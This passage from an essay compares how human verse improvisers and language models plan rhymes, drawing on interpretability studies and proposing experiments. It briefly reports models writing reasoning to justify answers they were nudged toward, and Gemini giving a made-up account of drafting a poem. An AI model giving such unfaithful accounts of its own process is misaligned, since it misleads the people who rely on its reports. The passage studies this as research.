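A deeper difference is that a model's plan depends entirely on the text so far. Given the same prompt, Claude has the same activations at the newline on every run, whichever second line it goes on to write, because chance enters only when the software picks a token. If a researcher typed "His hunger was like a" after the carrot line, Claude would continue exactly as if it had written those words itself. Two Basque singers who open with the same line, however, may have different endings in mind, and nobody could tell which from the words they have sung.

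People also seem to commit more firmly to a final word. Mendiluze could have ended on any of three words, and picked one before he began. Claude can start its line with "rabbit" and "habit" both still possible. But this is probably a difference of degree. Mateu Matas, the Mallorcan singer, can change his planned words more easily than their rhyme, so he may sometimes be holding on to a rhyme family more than to a planned word.

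People and models have also been shown to plan over very different distances. In Ma and Rui's couplets, the rhyme word came on average 8 tokens after the newline, while Mendiluze kept his ending in mind through an entire stanza. Nobody has shown a model doing anything comparable without writing its plan down.

### Starting from the other end of the couplet

In almost all the experiments on rhyme in models, researchers supplied the first line, so the model had the required sound before it wrote anything. A Basque singer is in the same position when somebody else sings the opening of the stanza. But skilled improvisers who can choose the first line themselves often settle the ending of the second line first, then find a first line to rhyme with it, as in the Cretan couplet where the boat was chosen to rhyme with the voters.

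A language model could in principle do this. It has to write the first line first, but it could represent *voters* while doing so and end the line on *boat* for that reason. This would be harder than any backward planning researchers have found so far, because the plan would have to span two lines, roughly twice as far as in the usual experiment, and determine another rhyme word.

Models don't seem to look that far ahead routinely. When Ma and Rui trained probes on ordinary text, the probes predicted the word 8 tokens ahead no better than a guess based on how common each word is. They did much better on couplets, where preparing early helps the model rhyme.

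In several studies, models have written both rhyming lines, but apparently nobody examined how they chose the rhymes. Hanna and Ameisen obtained their first lines by asking Qwen-3 32B for couplets and keeping only the first line of each. Ma and Rui did much the same with couplets by Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gurnee and colleagues had Claude write sonnets while they removed some of its internal word representations, but the quality of a sonnet doesn't show which rhyme word Claude chose first.

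*Language Models are Lazy Poets* has the largest collection, with 1.1 million poems written by 16 open models. The researchers counted *cat/hat* and *hat/cat* as the same pair, so their totals don't show which word came first.

How well each rhyme word fits the topic could help show which one the writer chose first. If a writer ends the first line freely and then looks for a rhyme, the first rhyme word should tend to fit better than the second. If the writer starts from the end of the couplet, the second should tend to fit better, as when *boat* comes first and *voters*, the word that belongs to the subject, comes second. Researchers could measure how closely each rhyme word relates to the topic in thousands of couplets by models and by improvisers. The result would only be suggestive, because a writer may also choose both words together.

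### Models that plan in writing

Many current models can write out their reasoning before answering, so they could work much as a poet does on paper. They could list rhymes, as Stephen Sondheim did, draft the second line first, and then present the couplet in the usual order. Maar and colleagues call planning *explicit* when the plan is part of the model's output and *implicit* when it exists only in the activations. All the model planning in the table is implicit.

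There is little evidence yet on explicit planning of rhyme. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) describes a way to train models to reason using examples of good work. Before writing a poem, one of these models broke the request down into themes, such as "sensory details", and points of style. In comparisons with poems by human experts, the model with 1.5 billion parameters won 7.8% of the time and the one with 7 billion won 25%. But the points of style in the published example include "unrhymed", so the example doesn't show how such a model would look for a rhyme.

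A model that can revise its work may still not rhyme well. In *Creating a digital poet* (2026), researchers took a model through a poetry workshop, with drafts, criticism and revision. The model wrote coherent free verse but could not reliably keep to strict metre and rhyme. The researchers suggest that strict forms may need specialised training or a different design.

Researchers could adapt a method from *R2-Write* (2026) to study how models revise rhymes. The method sorts the revisions in a model's written reasoning into three kinds: meeting the task's requirements, correcting facts or logic, and improving quality. Replacing a word that doesn't rhyme would presumably count as meeting a requirement. If researchers also noted where each rhyme word first appeared, they could see whether the model came up with it before the rest of the line.

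Even then, the model might not have chosen the word through its written reasoning. Maar and colleagues cite experiments in which Turpin and colleagues nudged models towards wrong answers and found that the models often wrote reasoning to justify them. The answer must have influenced the reasoning before the model wrote the answer down. Similarly, a model could list ten rhymes when its activations already made one of them the most likely choice. Researchers could test this by deleting that word from the list and checking whether the model still ended the line with it.

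### Problem, procedure and machinery

Whether people and models use the same strategy depends on how closely we describe it. In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can explain a system that processes information:

- The *computational* level is the problem the system solves, and why.
- The *algorithmic* level is the procedure it follows and the way it represents the information.
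- The *implementational* level is the physical machinery that carries out the procedure.

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the computation estimates that the answer is near 92, another uses the 6 and the 9 to work out that it ends in 5, and together they give 95. A child who learned addition at school would add 6 and 9, write down the 5, carry the 1 and then add the tens. Claude and the child have both memorised that 6 and 9 make 15, but they solve the problem by different procedures on different machinery.

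In verse, an improviser and a model working without a draft face broadly the same problem. The line has to make sense and end with the right sound, and neither can go back to change it. But improvisers usually also have something to say. Mendiluze wanted to make a point about the pills, and Kajo wanted to beat Rivo. Claude was only asked for a couplet, so it could choose a subject to fit the rhyme.

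A brain and a computer running a language model have little in common physically, and none of the studies claims otherwise.

The dispute is therefore about procedure, and the answer depends on how detailed the description is. Mendiluze, Claude and the sonnet program Hafez all choose the ending and then compose a line that leads to it, but they do so differently. Hafez deletes every ending but one and builds the poem backwards, word by word. Claude writes forwards with several endings still possible. Mendiluze started from an idea, put it into words and then chose a wording that was easy to rhyme.

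The comparison is worth making only if "the same procedure" means more than that one-sentence description. A reasonable standard is that people and models go through the same main steps in the same order, so that interfering with a step has similar effects on both. The alternative is *convergence*, in which the task leads different writers to produce similar lines, and to look ahead to some degree, but through different steps.

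### The case for a shared procedure

The best evidence for a shared procedure is that Claude resembles human improvisers in how it reaches the rhyme, as well as in the finished line. It has candidate rhyme words before it starts the line, and when researchers suppress one, it tends to write a different line that leads to another. A singer who replaces one prepared ending with another also has to change the lines that lead up to it.

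Late selection could have produced the carrot couplet too, so these intermediate steps count for more than the rhyme itself.

A model might also plausibly learn the human procedure from its training data. It learns by predicting text that people wrote, and some of those people chose their rhyme words first. Lines written towards an ending carry traces of it, such as a comparison included to bring in an animal whose name supplies the rhyme. A model that anticipates the ending should therefore predict the words before it more accurately. It could then learn to look ahead because human poets did, even though no poem in its training data records the order of composition. Nobody has tested this, but researchers could train one small model on verse whose endings were chosen in advance and another on verse whose endings were chosen late, then compare how the two models plan.

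The argument is much weaker for most open models, which can rhyme with little preparation. Even if Claude shares a procedure with Basque singers, language models in general may not.

### The case for convergence

Looking ahead makes rhyming easier for any writer, so practised singers have probably discovered that it helps to start from the rhyme, and training has probably pushed some models in that direction. The programmers of Hafez reached the same solution by thinking about the problem. Because the solution is so useful, finding it in writers as different as people and models is weak evidence that they have anything else in common.

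Unrhymed verse gives this argument some support. Sykäri compares rhyming improvisers with traditions that pair lines by meaning, so that one line restates or varies another, such as Finnish runo songs, Karelian laments and the ritual speech of the Indonesian island of Rote. In these traditions, the first line is often the strongest, or the lines are equally strong, but the last line is never the strongest. In the rhymed traditions she studied, the strong line comes last. Building towards the end therefore seems to belong to particular kinds of performance, including jokes, rather than to human composition in general.

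Models don't appear to have a single method for all planning. Maar and colleagues found that the attention heads which carry rhyme information in Gemma2 9B contribute little when the model chooses between *a* and *an* in answering a question. Hanna and Ameisen think models learn to plan piecemeal, starting with common tasks where planning most improves their predictions. A person may well use some of the same abilities to plan a rhyme, a shopping trip and a chess move. If so, a singer and a model are similar only in rhyming, a task that happens to reward both for the same thing.

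Finished poems don't show the order in which they were composed, but they do show that models repeat common rhymes more than people do. In *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, the most common 1% of rhyming pairs made up between 31% and 50% of each model's rhymes, compared with about 12% in a collection of poems by people. Every model used the word *light* in more than 40% of its poems.

Part of that gap may come from the samples. The human collection contained only 1,442 poems, mostly by published poets, and the most common pairs tend to make up a larger share of larger collections. Even if the difference is real, people and models could still use the same procedure, since two writers can both choose the rhyme first but differ in how many rhymes they consider. Freestyle rappers also fall back on favourite rhymes such as *MC* and *me*.

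Looking ahead is evidently not essential to rhyming, which is a problem for the convergence argument. Qwen-3 14B rhymes correctly about 60% of the time with little backward planning. Defenders of the argument could reply that 60% is not very good and that better rhymers plan more. Maar and colleagues found that models that rhyme well also score higher on their measures of planning. But larger models are better at most things, so rhyming and planning could improve together without one depending on the other.

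On present evidence, the safer explanation is convergence, meaning that people and models arrived at the strategy separately. Claude and the Basque singers both choose the rhyme first and then compose the line that leads to it, so the similarity goes beyond their output. But most of the other details either differ or are known for only one of them, and the usefulness of looking ahead is enough to explain what they share.

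### Why asking the writer is not enough

Most of the human evidence comes from what singers, rappers and poets say about their own work. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people are often wrong about what caused their own judgements. In one of their studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position when asked for their reasons.

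The singers' accounts still have some value. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know a good deal about what they are attending to and what they plan to do. A singer who says "I had the last word before I began" is reporting that kind of knowledge. An explanation of the choice, such as "I chose it because so many words end in *-ea*", is less trustworthy. Having the last word first is the claim that matters most for a constraint-first strategy, and it is one of the more believable things an improviser can report, especially straight after the performance.

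Models' accounts of their own methods are even less reliable. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of carrying the 1, but they had found it using a different method. They suggest that a model learns to explain addition from the explanations in its training data and learns to add by a separate process, so its explanation may not match its method.

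A language model can misdescribe how it wrote a poem. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for a short poem about elephants and a description of how it had written it. The model produced six rhyming lines and a six-step account that a human poet might have given. The account included jotting down phrases and reading the poem aloud several times, neither of which the model had done.

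Comșa and Shanahan propose that a model's report counts as introspection only if it is accurate and the internal state it describes helped to cause it. They think one report by another version of Gemini may qualify. The model correctly inferred from the consistency of its recent answers that the setting controlling the randomness of its output was low. But a model asked whether it had planned "rabbit" could answer the same way, by examining its own text and inferring that it must have planned the word because the line leads neatly to it. Similarly, a poet who rereads a well-constructed couplet may remember more planning than there was.

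Interventions on activations avoid the problem, but researchers have tried them on few models and mostly on single lines. Showing that a small model has no plan is also hard. Jacopin writes in *Planning or Improvisation?* that late selection is the simplest explanation of his results, but he no longer presents it as a finding, because he inferred it from failing to find anything else.

The evidence about people covers long stanzas but relies on people's memories, while the evidence about models comes from experiments but covers a few words at a time. Better evidence about either would help, but to compare their strategies, researchers mainly need to give people and models the same task.

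### Tests that could separate the two views

People and models should be compared under conditions that are as similar as possible. Improvisers who speak their lines aloud are a fair comparison for models that write without a draft, while poets working on paper are a better match for models that can reason in writing first. People and models should receive the same first lines, preferably new ones, so that neither can recall a familiar couplet.

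One test would change the rhyme partway through the line. An improviser sees "She felt a sudden sense of fright" on a screen and begins the second line. After two, four or six words, *fright* changes to *fear*, and the line must rhyme with *fear* instead. Researchers can make an equivalent change in a model by replacing its activations for the end of the first line with those from the version that ends in *fear*, while keeping the words it has already written. Judges who don't know whether or where the change happened then rate how well each line makes sense, and the researchers count how many rhyme.

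In other trials, *fright* would change to *night*, which needs no new rhyme. This would show how much of the damage comes from the interruption itself. Jacopin used a similar control in his patching experiments, inserting activations from a poem with the same rhyme.

If people and models share a procedure, changing the rhyme early in the line should harm both, because the first few words already lead towards the old rhyme. The harm should also grow at a similar rate as the line gets longer. If they produce similar verse by different procedures, the patterns could differ. Most likely, judging by Qwen-3, improvisers would struggle after two words, while the model would adapt easily until about halfway through the line, when it normally retrieves the rhyme sound.

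A second test would leave the rhyme alone but force a word into the middle of the line that makes the expected ending awkward. An improviser would hear the word through an earpiece and have to use it next. For a model, the researchers would add the word to the text. In the carrot couplet, they might add *powerful* after "His hunger was a", because *powerful* suits *habit* much better than *rabbit*.

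To interpret the result, researchers need to know which ending the writer had planned. They could ask improvisers to name their ending immediately after the line, and read the model's leading candidate at the newline. If people and the model use the same procedure, both should try about equally often to keep the original ending, perhaps by adding a phrase that makes room for it. If different procedures merely produce similar verse, improvisers might keep an ending that carries their point, while the model switches to whichever rhyme now fits best. To check that this difference isn't just due to improvisers having a point to make, the researchers should give both improvisers and the model a message to convey in half of the trials.

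The most revealing test would have the writer compose both lines of a couplet. Looking ahead to the rhyme while writing the second line is so useful that many kinds of writer might learn to do it. Choosing the second line's ending before the first line's is less obviously necessary, so finding that both people and models do this would be stronger evidence that they use the same procedure.

The researchers would ask improvisers for a couplet whose second line makes a given point, for example that the voters are no better than the president they elected, without specifying any rhyme words. On a few trials, they would stop the improvisers just before the first line and ask which word the couplet will end on. If the improvisers can answer at once, and such couplets usually end on similar words in other trials, the improvisers probably already had the ending in mind.

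In a model, the researchers would look in the activations for the couplet's last word before the model writes the first line. If they found *voters* there, they would replace it with another word that could express the same point, such as *crowd*, and let the model write both lines. A model that works like the Cretan singers should end its first line on a word that rhymes with *crowd*. A model that composes from left to right should end the first line much as before and choose the second rhyme word afterwards.
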